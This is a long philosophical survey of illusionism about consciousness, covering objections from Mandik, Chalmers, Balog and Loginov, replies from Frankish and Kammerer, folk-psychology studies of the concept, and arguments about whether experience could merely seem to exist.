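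A realist can explain which properties she means by telling people to look inward. Mandik thinks illusionists cannot do this, since they believe there is nothing to point to. They could say that they mean whatever realists mean, but different realists may mean different things. He recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of people who each have a box and call its contents a "beetle," although nobody can look in anyone else's box. The boxes may contain different things or nothing at all.

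Frankish replies that people learn the concept through a kind of game. Someone asks them to think about how coffee smells, to say where the colour of an after-image is, or to imagine a zombie, and claims that experience is private and indescribable. He says many people outside philosophy know these moves and children invent some of them. The concept may be incoherent, but an incoherent concept can have enough content for us to deny that anything fits it. For example, we understand "the largest whole number" well enough to know that there isn't one.

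Mandik's other objection is that too few people are fooled for there to be an illusion. A magician who makes a ball vanish from under a cup can amaze almost any audience, including people who know it is a trick, but looking inward does not have this effect. When Mandik sees an expanse of green, nothing about his experience seems to him to break the laws of nature. He thinks the sense of mystery appears only when someone compares the experience with a theory about the brain, and that this takes too much philosophical sophistication to count as an illusion.

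He therefore recommends "qualia quietism", neither affirming nor denying that qualia exist. Scientists can go on studying consciousness in its clearer, functional senses. Frankish thinks this is sound advice but poor therapy, and compares it to a comedy sketch in which Bob Newhart plays a psychiatrist who tells his patient only to "Stop it!" Frankish expects people to go on finding experience mysterious until someone explains why it seems so.

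### What people outside philosophy think

If Mandik is right, people who have not studied philosophy should rarely share the intuition that experience is a special problem. Chalmers assumes that the intuition is strong and widespread, but says this is an empirical question that researchers have studied surprisingly little.

In a 2010 study, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked people whether a robot could see red and whether it could feel pain. Philosophers tended to answer no to both questions. People without philosophical training were much more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so people who shared the philosophers' concept should have treated the two alike. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have a single category that covers both.

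Chalmers says he predicted this result in 1996. In his view, "see" and "feel pain" can both refer to a function or to an experience, but "see" more readily suggests the function. People may have meant only that the robot could detect red things. This would explain their answers, but it would also mean that we can't tell from the question about red whether people have the concept.

For Sytsma and Machery, attributing such states to some agents and not others is not enough to show that someone has the concept, because she may be responding to how those agents behave or function. Refusing to believe that a robot feels pain therefore does not prove that she is thinking about felt qualities.

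Rodrigo Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a different kind of study, in which Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked participants whether science would one day fully explain each of a range of phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less likely participants were to think science would fully explain it. This is some evidence for Chalmers's assumption, but it does not show that most participants see a hard problem, because people can think one thing is harder to explain than another and still expect science to explain both.

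Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) are more sceptical. In *No Problem*, they extended the robot study to more than one culture and argue that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes this as the leading interpretation of the research. In a review summarised in the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (2023), Kevin Reuter points out that people rarely use the word "consciousness" in conversation, that they usually mean only being awake when they do, and that no other everyday word expresses the idea of phenomenal consciousness.

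These findings support Mandik's claim that the illusion is less common than the Müller-Lyer illusion. But they do not show that ordinary people lack felt qualities, since a person could feel pain all her life without forming a general concept of feeling. Balog thinks anyone can easily learn the philosophers' terms, because everyone already attends to their own experiences in private.

None of these studies directly tests Frankish's reply to Mandik, that people reliably come to see a hard problem once someone introduces them to the idea. Researchers could test it by teaching the idea in neutral terms to people who have never met it and counting how many find it convincing. Even if many did, this wouldn't show whether the lesson had revealed a real feature of their experience or taught them a mistake.

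The studies also matter for theories of how the illusion arises. In a commentary on Chalmers, Irvine says there is very little evidence either way, but that some people may not have these intuitions. She argues that this possibility does not fit well with current explanations of the intuitions. If the puzzle comes from something built into every human brain, as Graziano's and Shabasson's theories suggest, it is hard to see why some people would never feel it.

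## Whether experience could merely seem to exist

Many people who do find experience mysterious think that illusionism refutes itself. Their argument takes three lines:

1. If experience is an illusion, it seems to exist.
2. Nothing can seem to exist unless someone has an experience.
3. So if experience is an illusion, experience exists.

Line 1 only repeats what illusionists believe. Line 2 comes from Descartes, who was certain that he seemed to see light even if a demon was deceiving him. This argument does not need a deceiver, because illusionists themselves say that experience seems to exist. If the argument works, illusionism contradicts itself, and no discovery about the brain could make it true.

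### The no-gap thesis

Realists often defend line 2 with what Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls the no-gap thesis, which is that there is no difference between a felt quality seeming to exist and actually existing. A drawing can look like a solid Penrose triangle when no such object exists, but on this view pain cannot seem to exist when it doesn't.

Frankish quotes two well-known statements of the idea that experience cannot merely seem to exist. John Searle wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality." Saul Kripke wrote that in the case of the mind "there is no 'appearance' beyond the mental phenomenon itself." Kripke also held that if someone's situation is, from her own point of view, just as it would be if she were in pain, then she is in pain.

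Realists who use the thesis against illusionism mean that the appearance of a pain is the pain itself. Beghetto points out that the thesis has to mean more than that people cannot tell the two apart, since twins are still two people even if a neighbour cannot tell them apart. If the pain and its appearance are the same thing, the illusion is ruled out, because introspection can misrepresent a pain only if the pain and its representation are separate things, one of which causes the other. Some realists therefore say that introspection presents our experiences to us directly, without representing them.

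Illusionists think of introspection as a kind of detector that responds to a state separate from itself. Such a detector can be wrong, just as a smoke alarm can go off when there is no smoke. This picture conflicts with the no-gap thesis, which denies any gap between an experience and its appearance, so a realist who simply asserts the thesis has not yet given a reason to prefer it. Beghetto adds that the strict version of the thesis may be hard to make sense of. An appearance normally requires something that appears, and it is not clear what that could be if the appearance and the experience are identical.

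### Three meanings of "seems"

Suppose a woman looks at a leaf, and it seems to her that she is having a "greenish" experience. Frankish uses this word for the supposed felt quality of seeing green. The sentence can mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "seems" | What is true of the woman | Does it follow that something feels greenish? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt appearance | She is in a state that feels the way a greenish experience feels | Yes, because the description already includes the feeling |
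| Judgement | She is disposed to judge that her experience is greenish | Only if judging requires feeling |
| Introspective representation | Her brain represents her visual state as greenish | Only if representing requires feeling |

These three lines fail because "seems" is ambiguous, as it was in the six-step Cartesian argument. An illusionist rejects line 1 if "seems" refers to a felt appearance, and line 2 if it refers to a judgement or a representation. No single meaning lets her accept both lines, so the argument does not show that she contradicts herself.

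Beghetto draws a similar conclusion about the no-gap thesis. If "appearance" means a felt appearance, an illusionist can accept that any felt appearance would be as it appears while denying that there are any, just as one can accept that every unicorn has a horn while denying that there are unicorns. If "appearance" means a disposition to judge, the thesis says that nobody could be disposed to judge that they have a felt quality without having one. That claim would rule out illusionism, but it is far from obvious.

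Kripke's version is ambiguous in the same way. Someone in the same situation as a person in pain may have the same feelings, in which case she is in pain by definition. Or she may only make the same judgements, and then we need a further argument to show that she feels anything.

People can easily shift from one meaning of a word to another without noticing. Experiments described in *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019) suggest that even competent speakers do this with verbs such as "appear." When a sentence used the verb in its less common sense, to describe how things felt, people still tended to infer that the person described believed what appeared to her, although only the more common sense supports that inference. In the three-line argument, the shift goes the other way, from a judgement to a feeling, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that this is what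 goes wrong.

Both sides agree that illusionism and the no-gap thesis, in the form that matters, cannot both be true. A realist who is sure of the thesis concludes that illusionism is impossible, while someone who thinks illusionism might be true concludes that the thesis is false. Beghetto thinks this favours illusionists, because they need only the possibility that they are right. That seems correct for the charge of self-refutation, since whoever makes the charge has to prove it, but it does not make illusionism more likely to be true.

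### Retreating to "it seems"

Frankish considers another version of the objection, about how people report their experiences. A woman says that there is a green patch on the wall. If challenged, she can retreat to saying that there seems to be one. But she cannot sensibly retreat again and say that there seems to seem to be one. Her second claim is already as cautious as possible, so there is apparently nothing left for her to be wrong about.

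Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting someone's sincere and attentive report of how things seem to her. But he thinks that being cautious about the wall does not make her an authority on her own mind. When she says only that the wall seems green, she stops making a claim about the wall, but that does not mean she has detected a greenish feel. Following Dennett, he suggests that her authority is like a storyteller's. Nobody can correct a storyteller about what happens in her story, but the events in it need not have happened.

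The comparison is weak in one respect, because people with toothache don't choose what happens as storytellers do. Frankish could reply that the story comes from brain processes the person does not control. He also accepts a weaker no-gap thesis, that a person would notice no difference between introspection that represented a felt quality accurately and introspection that did not. This explains why she finds it so hard to imagine being wrong, and it is consistent with her being wrong every time.

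### Whether the illusion must feel like something

A realist can accept that the illusion is a representation and still insist that it must have a feel. To be fooled into thinking there is a tree ahead, a person needs something that looks like a tree. Similarly, it seems that to be fooled into thinking she has a greenish experience, she needs something that feels greenish. If that feeling is real, illusionism is false. If it is another illusion, that illusion must have a feel too, and so on without end.

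Derk Pereboom has suggested that introspection may be wrong about the qualitative nature of our experiences. According to Frankish, Pereboom allows illusionists to concede that introspection seems to present an experience in a greenish way, and then to say that this is a further illusion, in which introspection misrepresents its own way of presenting things. Pereboom argues that this does not lead to an infinite regress. One reason to agree is that a further misrepresentation is needed only if a person attends to how introspection presents her experience, and nobody does this for more than a step or two.

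Frankish answers that the regress never starts, because a representation need not have the quality it represents. A novel can describe a deafening noise without making a sound. On his view, an introspective state represents a greenish feel because of what causes the state or what it does in the brain, so the state need not feel greenish itself.

Frankish's answer is simpler, but it leaves him with more to explain. Reading a description of a noise is nothing like hearing the noise, whereas the woman's awareness of green seems vivid and immediate. Pereboom at least admits that the presentation seems to have a feel. Both answers stop the regress, but neither explains why the illusion is so vivid.

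A related objection is that an illusion needs an audience, and watching an illusion is itself an experience. Frankish agrees with Dennett that there is no inner stage of the kind Dennett called the Cartesian theatre. On this view, the illusion fools the whole person, not a smaller observer inside them. Once the brain has produced an introspective representation, many unconscious processes react to it, and these reactions together make up the person's being impressed by it. Frankish compares this to fringe events around a town, with no official show in a central auditorium.

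### A machine that swaps pain and pleasure

Realists do not have to accept the no-gap thesis. Many of them, especially physicalists, accept that introspection can be mistaken. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that this creates problems.

Shabasson imagines a chamber with wires attached to the occupant's brain. On one setting, she spends ten minutes in an excruciating state, but her awareness presents it as intensely pleasant, and she remembers and reports it that way. On the other, she is in a state of intense pleasure that her awareness presents as excruciating. Shabasson bets that anyone would choose the first setting. If so, what the ten minutes are like for the occupant depends entirely on her awareness, not on the state she is aware of. He concludes that the supposed felt state plays no role and that realists who allow such errors should drop it.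 He argues that the other forms of realism, including those that make introspection infallible, are also incoherent.

A realist can answer that the possibility of small errors about experience does not show that large ones are possible. Someone may misjudge whether an ache is dull or throbbing, but it does not follow that she could be in agony, attend to it for ten minutes and find it delightful. On this modest no-gap thesis, we cannot be completely wrong about an experience we are attending to. The thesis would be enough to refute illusionism, but the realist would have to argue for it. The realist could also say that the chamber only moves the felt quality from the underlying state to the occupant's awareness, where the pleasure would be just as real.

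### Why illusionism is so hard to take in

Illusionists still have to explain why so many intelligent people find their view absurd. Kammerer calls this the illusion meta-problem. He thinks it is the hardest part of the illusion problem, and that just saying the illusion is very strong does not solve it.

Kammerer is certain that he has two hands, and it would take extraordinary evidence to change his mind, but he can easily imagine being wrong, because he might be dreaming or be a brain in a vat. He is also certain that he is having a visual experience of his friend's red dress. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to be having this experience, he can't separate the seeming from the experience. Certainty alone doesn't explain this difficulty, because he is very sure about his hands too.

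Kammerer uses this contrast against Graziano, who has compared our resistance to illusionism with people's resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. People found Newton's claim hard to believe, but Kammerer thinks they could easily picture what it would mean for white light not to be as it looked.

Pereboom suggests that we resist the idea that experience merely seems to exist because we cannot check introspection against anything else, as we can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. Kammerer answers with an imaginary particle that only one instrument can detect. Building the instrument takes all the gold on Earth, so there will never be a second one to check it against. Physicists using it could still easily imagine that it was faulty. Being unable to check a source therefore does not make it hard to imagine that the source is wrong.

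Pereboom also uses an example from the philosopher Rogers Albritton to argue that we can accept errors of introspection. At a fraternity initiation, the members show a newcomer a razor, blindfold him, and tell him that the razor is about to cut his throat. When an icicle touches his skin, he takes the sensation for pain.

Most people accept that a student who feels cold could jump to the conclusion that he is in pain. Kammerer says that they are accepting a false judgement. He then asks us to suppose that, for a moment, everything appeared to the student exactly as if he were in pain, so that careful attention would have confirmed it. Most of us would then say that the student really was in pain for that moment. We can accept that someone misjudges an experience, but not that an experience seems to exist when it doesn't.

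### Kammerer's derivation

Kammerer offers an explanation of this in *The illusion of conscious experience*. He proposes that people have an innate, automatic understanding of minds, which they apply to themselves as well as to others and could not easily put into words. He sums up the relevant part of it in four principles:

- Things can appear to people, and the appearance can be correct or incorrect.
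- Things appear to a person because she passively undergoes some inner state. Such a state is what we call an experience.
- What appears to her is whatever her inner state most resembles. For example, the presence of a red rose appears to her when she is in the inner state that resembles it more closely than any of her other possible inner states would.
- An experience of something is the inner state that makes that thing appear.

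These principles make ordinary illusions easy to understand. In Kammerer's example, a woman called Julie has an experience of a red rose. Her inner state resembles the presence of a red rose whether or not one is in front of her, so a rose can appear to her when none is there.

Now suppose that what appears to Julie is one of her own experiences:

1. It appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose.
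2. So she is in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose.
3. An experience of a red rose is itself one of the inner states she could be in.
4. Nothing resembles a thing as much as the thing itself.
5. So the inner state she is in is an experience of a red rose.

It follows that an experience can never merely seem to exist. The same reasoning works in reverse. If Julie is having an experience of a red rose, she is in the state that most resembles such an experience, so it must seem to her that she is having one. The everyday understanding of minds therefore implies two claims that philosophers associate with Descartes: we cannot be wrong about our experiences, and we cannot be unaware of them.

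If Kammerer is right, illusionism sounds contradictory because our everyday notion of an appearance already contains an experience. Suppose someone uses "out" in a ball game to mean "called out by the umpire." She cannot make sense of a player who was called out but was not out. She can once she has another notion of being out, such as one based on what a camera would show.

Kammerer offers such a replacement notion, using "appearance" in a technical sense to mean a momentary disposition to believe something, which persists whatever else the person believes. In this sense, it can appear to Julie without contradiction that she has felt experiences when she has none. He accepts the surprising consequence that, in the everyday sense of "seems," experience does not even seem to exist, because if it did, it would exist. So illusionists can call experience an illusion only in a technical sense,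 and people who hear the claim in the everyday sense are right to find it incoherent.

The explanation has some independent support. Aristotle and Epicurus both thought that perceiving something involves a likeness of it, which suggests that the principle of resemblance comes naturally to people. Our everyday understanding of other subjects also contains mistakes, such as the idea that a vacuum cleaner uses a basic force of suction. But Kammerer presents no experiments, and says he aims to show how the puzzle could arise, not to argue that the theory is true.

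The derivation also requires that what appears is whatever the inner state resembles most. If a state only had to resemble an experience closely enough, something similar to an experience of red could make that experience appear, and false appearances of experience would be possible. Kammerer says this understanding of minds is innate, so he also has to explain why some people do not seem to find experience puzzling.

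A realist can accept the whole account and add that our everyday understanding of minds is correct. Kammerer does not argue against this here, but he gives illusionists a reply to people who reject their view because it sounds absurd, since it would sound just as absurd if it were true.

### Representing a quality that nothing has

Illusionists say that people judge that they have felt qualities, or that their brains represent them as having such qualities. The strongest remaining objections concern how a mind could make that judgment or form that representation if nothing has ever had a felt quality.

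One of them would make illusionism contradictory after all. Illusionists believe that people have thoughts. In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, Goff points out that a growing number of philosophers think thought is a form of consciousness. If they are right, then judging or representing anything requires experience, and line 2 of the argument is true whatever "seems" means. Goff finds this view persuasive but does not defend it there, and notes that Frankish assumes the opposite without arguing for it.

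The view is controversial, and it has to account for ordinary cases of thought without experience. For example, people know what six times four makes even when they aren't thinking about it. Supporters might say that this counts as knowledge only because it can become a conscious thought. Until they establish this, Goff's point shows that illusionism depends on an assumption about thought, but not that the assumption is false.

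Balog also asks how we could have ideas of felt qualities if nothing has those qualities. We can think about unicorns, although there are none, because we can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn. But the idea of how red feels seems too simple for anyone to have put it together out of other ideas. Joseph Levine adds that we can think quite precisely about each of a huge range of such qualities. Balog argues that if our ideas of felt qualities have a definite meaning, it would be a miracle that we had all formed ideas of qualities that nothing has. If they have no meaning, she argues, introspection produces only "mental junk," and illusionists have no false belief to explain. She suspects that people overlook this problem because they do have felt qualities, which makes thinking about them seem easy.

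*Establishing Illusionism* presents a similar difficulty, the "pre-illusion problem." Illusionists reject felt qualities because such qualities would conflict with physics. The objection is that people can learn what a felt quality is like only by having one, so nobody could know about the conflict unless felt qualities existed. Illusionists can reply that a description is enough. An engineer can tell from a description that a perpetual-motion machine would break the laws of physics, and illusionists can likewise start from realists' descriptions of felt qualities. This reply doesn't explain how anyone came up with those descriptions, which is also Balog's question.

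Levine offers a realist answer, suggesting that when we think about what an experience is like, its felt quality is part of the thought. Balog defends a developed version of this idea. Frankish doubts that it explains much, because putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. Following Rey, he argues that some further mechanism would have to detect the quality and pass that information to the rest of the brain. Illusionists could then use that mechanism in their own explanation and leave out the quality.

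His argument weakens the realists' advantage, but it doesn't give illusionists an account of how we can represent such qualities. They can't use the most familiar kind of account here, on which an idea is about whatever causes it. They could say that this ability is basic and has no explanation, but most of them are illusionists because they want everything about the mind to have a physical explanation.

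### Frankish's two proposals

Frankish suggests that an idea of a felt quality might get its meaning from its role in a person's thinking. The word "and" works something like this, since nobody learns it by pointing to an object, and a person understands it if she can reason with it correctly. The idea of a greenish feel might get its meaning from its links to the sight of leaves, other colours, memories, emotions, and what the person is ready to do.

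This would avoid the miracle, because people with similar brains would have ideas with similar roles. But Balog calls the proposal hand-waving. Frankish lists the kinds of links that might matter without saying which would make an idea an idea of a feeling, and he does not explain why an idea that consists of many links should seem so simple and direct.

His other proposal is that these ideas have two parts. One is a general idea of a phenomenal property, roughly a simple, intrinsic property of experience that we know directly through introspection. People might be born with this idea, work it out for themselves or pick it up from their culture. The other is an ability to recognise particular sensory states when they occur. Together they give the woman the idea of "this kind of phenomenal property." Frankish compares her to a believer at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm."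 The believer's words make sense, and something in the room prompts them, but there is no ectoplasm. Kammerer's theory also divides these ideas into two parts, for example the idea of red and a general idea of experience.

This answers Balog's dilemma better, because the idea has a meaning although nothing fits it, and forming it took no miracle. It also helps with Levine's point about range and precision, since the woman would have as many ideas of felt colours as sensory states she can tell apart, and the differences among those states are real.

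This account does not explain the general idea of a felt quality. Frankish describes that idea without mentioning feeling, and a property could apparently be simple, intrinsic and immediately known without feeling like anything. If "felt" is part of the idea, Frankish has to say where that part comes from. If it is not, he seems to have described a different idea from the one people have. He might answer that "felt" adds nothing, just as he doubts that weak illusionists can say what is left of a felt quality once they have given up its suspicious features. A realist will reply that feeling is what she has been talking about all along.

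The séance comparison has the same gap. The believer misdescribes something she can see, such as a strip of cloth, and the cloth looks a certain way to her. In the case of experience, illusionists have to account for that look itself.

### Incoherent or only hard to believe

Illusionism is coherent if it is possible to judge or represent something without feeling anything. Many realists accept that this is possible, so they have no reason to call illusionism a contradiction. Those who think that all thought is conscious can call it one, but they first need to defend that theory of thought. Illusionism lacks a good account of how we represent felt qualities, which is a serious gap but doesn't make it contradictory.

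Illusionism is unusually hard to believe, and Kammerer plausibly explains why it would be hard to believe even if it were true. But the view could be coherent and still be very unlikely. Whether being sure you have a toothache is a good enough reason to reject illusionism is a separate question.

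## Whether our certainty is good evidence of experience

Chalmers does not think illusionists contradict themselves, but he rejects their view because he thinks it is obvious that people feel pain. Strawson and Harris are just as sure that experience exists. However, illusionists expect people to be sure of this whether or not it is true, so it is unclear how much evidence this certainty provides.

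### Chalmers's argument from pain

In 1939 the British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a proof that there is a world outside our minds. He held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external objects exist. He said that anyone who denied he knew he had hands might as well suggest he did not know he was standing up and talking.

Chalmers offers a "Moorean" argument against illusionism:

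1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

He thinks it is more obvious that people feel pain than that any philosophical view is true, including the views that lead people to illusionism. He accepts the second premise, that no one feels pain if strong illusionism is true, because feeling pain is "almost by definition" an experience and strong illusionists deny that anyone has experiences.

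An illusionist can reply that "feeling pain" has two meanings. If it means being in a distressing state that you want to stop, illusionists agree that people feel pain, so the second premise is false. If it means being in a state with a felt hurtfulness, the second premise is true, but whether anyone feels pain in that sense is what is in dispute.

Chalmers answers that people who look inward find it obvious that they feel pain in the second sense. He thinks illusionists should therefore say outright that nobody feels pain, a conclusion Dennett reached in 1978, in "Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain". If they admit that people feel pain in that sense, they still have to explain why brain processes come with that feeling, which is the hard problem.

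The philosopher Daniel Stoljar defends a similar argument against the charge that it assumes its conclusion. He argues that a woman with toothache can know she is in pain without first settling any philosophical question, just as Moore could know he had hands by looking at them. This is a fair description of how she comes to believe she is in pain, and she does not have to assume that illusionism is false. But she does have to be right to trust introspection, which illusionists have argued is unreliable on this point.

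### When science overrules the obvious

Kammerer (2022) argues in *How can you be so sure?* that realists cannot show, without begging the question, that the claim about pain has the support this argument needs. Loginov (2024) sets out Kammerer's reasoning in detail in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*.

Kammerer accepts that Moore's method works against sceptics, who point out that we might be deceived but give no positive reason to think we are. It does not work against a well-supported scientific theory. Snapping the fingers of both hands at once seems to show that two events in different places can happen at exactly the same moment for everyone, but it does not refute Einstein's theory of relativity, which implies that they cannot.

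Kammerer thinks illusionism is more like relativity than scepticism, because illusionists give positive reasons for it. They argue that felt qualities do not fit with the rest of science, and that we can explain why people believe in them without supposing that they exist. To reject illusionism on the grounds that it is obviously false, a realist would need what Kammerer calls "super-Moorean" certainty, which would entitle her to rule it out even if strong scientific and philosophical arguments supported it.

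A realist may well say that she has this kind of certainty. Kammerer then asks whether it is equally certain that she has it. Illusionists can argue that people would feel entitled to supreme certainty about experience even if they were not entitled to it. If she answers that her entitlement is supremely certain too, the illusionist can challenge that claim in the same way, and so on.

Kammerer thinks realists lose this exchange because the claims eventually become too complicated. It is common sense that people feel pain, but common sense probably doesn't settle whether it is obvious that it is obvious that it is obvious that they do. The realist would then have to rely on a philosophical theory, such as the view that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. That theory already implies that illusionism is false, so she would be assuming what she set out to prove.

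Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares this with an argument of Hume's. Hume argued that because people make mistakes when they add long columns of figures, we should slightly doubt even that seven and five make twelve. We might also be wrong about how much to doubt it, which adds a further doubt, and so on until no confidence remains.

Schwitzgebel replies that each new doubt may be smaller than the last. Suppose someone starts 100% confident, subtracts 5 percentage points for her first doubt, then 2.5, then 1.25, and keeps halving. Her confidence never falls below 90%. She might also decide that an earlier doubt was excessive and become more confident again. Or she might stop there if nothing about her situation calls for further doubt.

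Kammerer answered in the comments under Schwitzgebel's post. He said that his doubts all tend in the same direction, because any special relation that could justify supreme certainty would be as hard to fit into science as experience is. He added that it does not help if the doubts shrink, since his point is that we eventually run out of common-sense intuitions. Schwitzgebel suggested that being certain of something may already include being disposed to be certain that one is certain, so we don't need a new intuition at each stage. Kammerer replied that this is itself a debatable philosophical claim.

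Kammerer's argument is more effective against realists who want to convince illusionists than against realists who only want to know the truth. A child can know that she has hands without knowing what justifies her certainty. If people can know things in this way, a realist may know that she feels pain even though she cannot defend that knowledge at every stage of Kammerer's exchange. But she would not have given an illusionist, who has grounds to doubt introspection, any reason to share her confidence.

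### Whether the felt side of pain is common sense

Loginov doubts that illusionism deserves the comparison with relativity. Einstein's theory made specific predictions that scientists later confirmed, and it shaped a large body of research, while illusionism has no comparable record. Illusionists point out, for example, that no single place in the brain brings all our conscious information together, but Loginov notes that this is compatible with nearly every theory of consciousness, including belief in souls. If the case for illusionism is much weaker than the case for relativity, realists may not need supreme certainty.

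However, Loginov also thinks that Chalmers's argument is less obvious than Moore's. Moore relied on the idea that things like hands can exist when nobody perceives them, which everyone understands. Loginov gives the example of putting a kettle on the stove and going to another room to write, fully expecting the kettle to still be there and the water to boil. Chalmers relies on the idea that wherever there is pain, there is "something it is like" to have it, and Loginov finds that even philosophy students need some time to learn to use that phrase as philosophers do.

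Loginov illustrates the difficulty with a patient who tells his doctor that his pain feels as if something is pricking him from the inside. An illusionist can accept this answer, because it only compares one state with another. The realist may say that it leaves out how the pain really feels, but she can then only point inward and say that it feels like *this*. Loginov argues that an illusionist can accept a description of the pain in ordinary words, and that a realist who merely points to her pain is no longer relying on common sense.

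One of his supporting arguments does not work. He says that the link between pain and experience cannot be true by definition, because Chalmers admits that illusionism is coherent and nobody can coherently deny a definition. But an illusionist can accept that feeling pain is an experience by definition and still deny that anyone feels pain, just as someone can accept that wives are married by definition and say without contradiction that there are no wives. Chalmers recommends this position to illusionists.

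Loginov's point about ordinary language is better, and it fits the evidence that people without philosophical training do not group seeing red and feeling pain together. But a realist can answer that a person may know that her pains hurt long before she can say what philosophers mean by a felt quality. Loginov accepts that a child can feel joy before learning the word, but he doubts that the same is true of the concept of phenomenal consciousness, which he thinks students learn from philosophers.

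Kammerer is closer to Chalmers on this question. He agrees that illusionists deny some, though not all, of what seems obvious about pain.

### Acquaintance as a ground for certainty

Loginov deliberately leaves out acquaintance, which many realists regard as the real basis of their certainty. When a woman sees that her hand is burnt, she depends on a causal chain from the hand through her eyes to her brain, and something could go wrong anywhere along it. Those who believe in acquaintance say there is no such chain between her and the painfulness of the burn. Chalmers holds that anyone who has a felt quality is automatically acquainted with it, and Strawson means much the same when he says that the having is the knowing.

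If this is right, she is entitled to her certainty because she is aware of the pain itself, not because she feels convinced. *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency* describes a strong claim of this kind by Philip Goff, that our judgements about our current experience are about as well justified as simple mathematical judgements, and better justified than ordinary judgements about what we perceive. Anna Giustina has developed a theory of "primitive introspection", which is supposed to give infallible knowledge by acquaintance. Beghetto examines whether it could block the illusionists' claim that introspection could misrepresent an unfelt state as a felt one.

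Frankish objects that this kind of certainty would be useless to the person who had it. No causal process could rule out every possibility of error, so acquaintance cannot be a causal process. But a pain can affect what people think or say only through representations, which can be wrong. The certainty that comes from acquaintance therefore "could never be communicated, either to others or even to ourselves."

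Suppose the woman says, "I am certain that this hurts." Processes in her brain made her say this, and they would have done so even if her brain had misrepresented her state. The same is true when she silently tells herself that she is certain, and when a philosopher types that experience is beyond doubt. If Frankish is right, none of this is evidence that anyone is acquainted with their own experience.

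He also objects that our reactions and associations seem to affect what our experiences are like, as when a drinker who has gone off a coffee finds that it no longer tastes the same. On the acquaintance theory, we are not acquainted with these reactions, so they should not affect how the coffee feels. A realist could say that they affect only our judgements about the feel. But then people could often be wrong about what their experiences are like, which is an odd result for a theory meant to explain why they cannot be wrong.

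Frankish also asks who is acquainted with the pain. In cognitive science, information is available to a person when her brain spreads it widely enough to guide her thought and action, which requires representations. Acquaintance seems to require a subject who exists before any of this happens. Frankish thinks we could imagine any object having this kind of subjectivity, and he suspects that it is a fiction that introspection produces.

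Chalmers connects acquaintance to thought by arguing that a person's belief about her own pain is partly made of the pain, so nobody could have that belief without the experience. A zombie would say the same words but would not have the same belief. On this account, the pain that justifies the woman's certainty is also part of her belief.

This still does not explain why she says that she is certain, since the zombie says so too. The realist can answer that what justifies a belief need not be what makes someone express it. Two students may write out the same proof, one because she understands it and the other because he has memorised it, and only the first is justified in believing its conclusion. But an examiner could tell the students apart by asking a new question, whereas a zombie would answer every question exactly as we do. The comparison shows how two people could say the same thing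 with different justification, but it gives an illusionist no reason to think that we are better justified than the zombie.

### The debunking argument

Suppose a man believes his house is haunted because he hears footsteps at night, and a plumber shows him that the pipes make the noise. There could still be a ghost, but the man has lost his reason for believing in one. Philosophers call this debunking a belief. Some have tried to debunk belief in God, or in objective moral truths, by explaining why people would hold these beliefs even if they were false.

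Chalmers formulates a similar argument about consciousness, although he does not accept it:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they do, we are not justified in holding them.
3. So we are not justified in holding our beliefs about consciousness.

Someone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to keep believing in experience, although the conclusion itself is not that experience is an illusion. Theories of how a brain could come to report felt qualities, such as Graziano's and Shabasson's, are attempts to supply the explanation the argument requires.

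Many realists think such an explanation must exist. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, scientists could in principle trace the causes of someone's saying "No brain process could be this pain" without mentioning an experience. A few realists might deny this and say that experience affects behaviour in ways no physical or functional theory could capture, but Chalmers prefers other replies.

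He points out that explaining what people are disposed to say may not explain what they believe. He thinks a belief about pain is partly made of pain, and if so, nobody could fully explain the belief without explaining the pain.

He also questions the assumption that a belief about something is justified only if that thing helped to cause it. The assumption is plausible for ghosts and tables, which we know about through their effects. But someone who is directly acquainted with her pain would be justified in believing she has it, even if the pain did not help to cause her belief. This reply depends on the case that we have such direct acquaintance.

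His remaining reply concerns the word "independent." A physicist might explain why a woman believes there is a table by describing particles and light, without using the word "table." Her belief is still justified, because those particles make up the table and caused her belief. Similarly, an explanation of our beliefs about experience might leave out the word "experience" and still describe something that experience does. To debunk those beliefs, an illusionist needs an explanation in which experience plays no part under any description.

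This reply especially helps physicalists who believe in felt qualities. If a pain is a brain process, an explanation that mentions the process mentions the pain, whether or not the scientist calls it that. The illusionist must then argue that the process is not a felt pain, and explaining what causes people's beliefs does not settle whether it is.

### The coincidence argument

Chalmers thinks that his replies to the debunking argument work, but he admits to some discomfort with them. So much of what we say about experience seems explicable without it that our being right about it looks like a strange coincidence. An illusionist can turn this into an argument of its own:

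1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, and the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

Chalmers uses "intuitions" to mean dispositions to make certain judgements and reports, which a zombie would share. So it does not help the realist to say that our beliefs contain our experiences or are justified by our acquaintance with them.

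The argument is most damaging to the view that feelings exist but cause nothing, because that view needs a lucky set of laws to pair brain processes with the right feelings. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mocks the idea that a philosopher's brain could make him write papers about his experience that happen to be right "by a separate and additional miracle."

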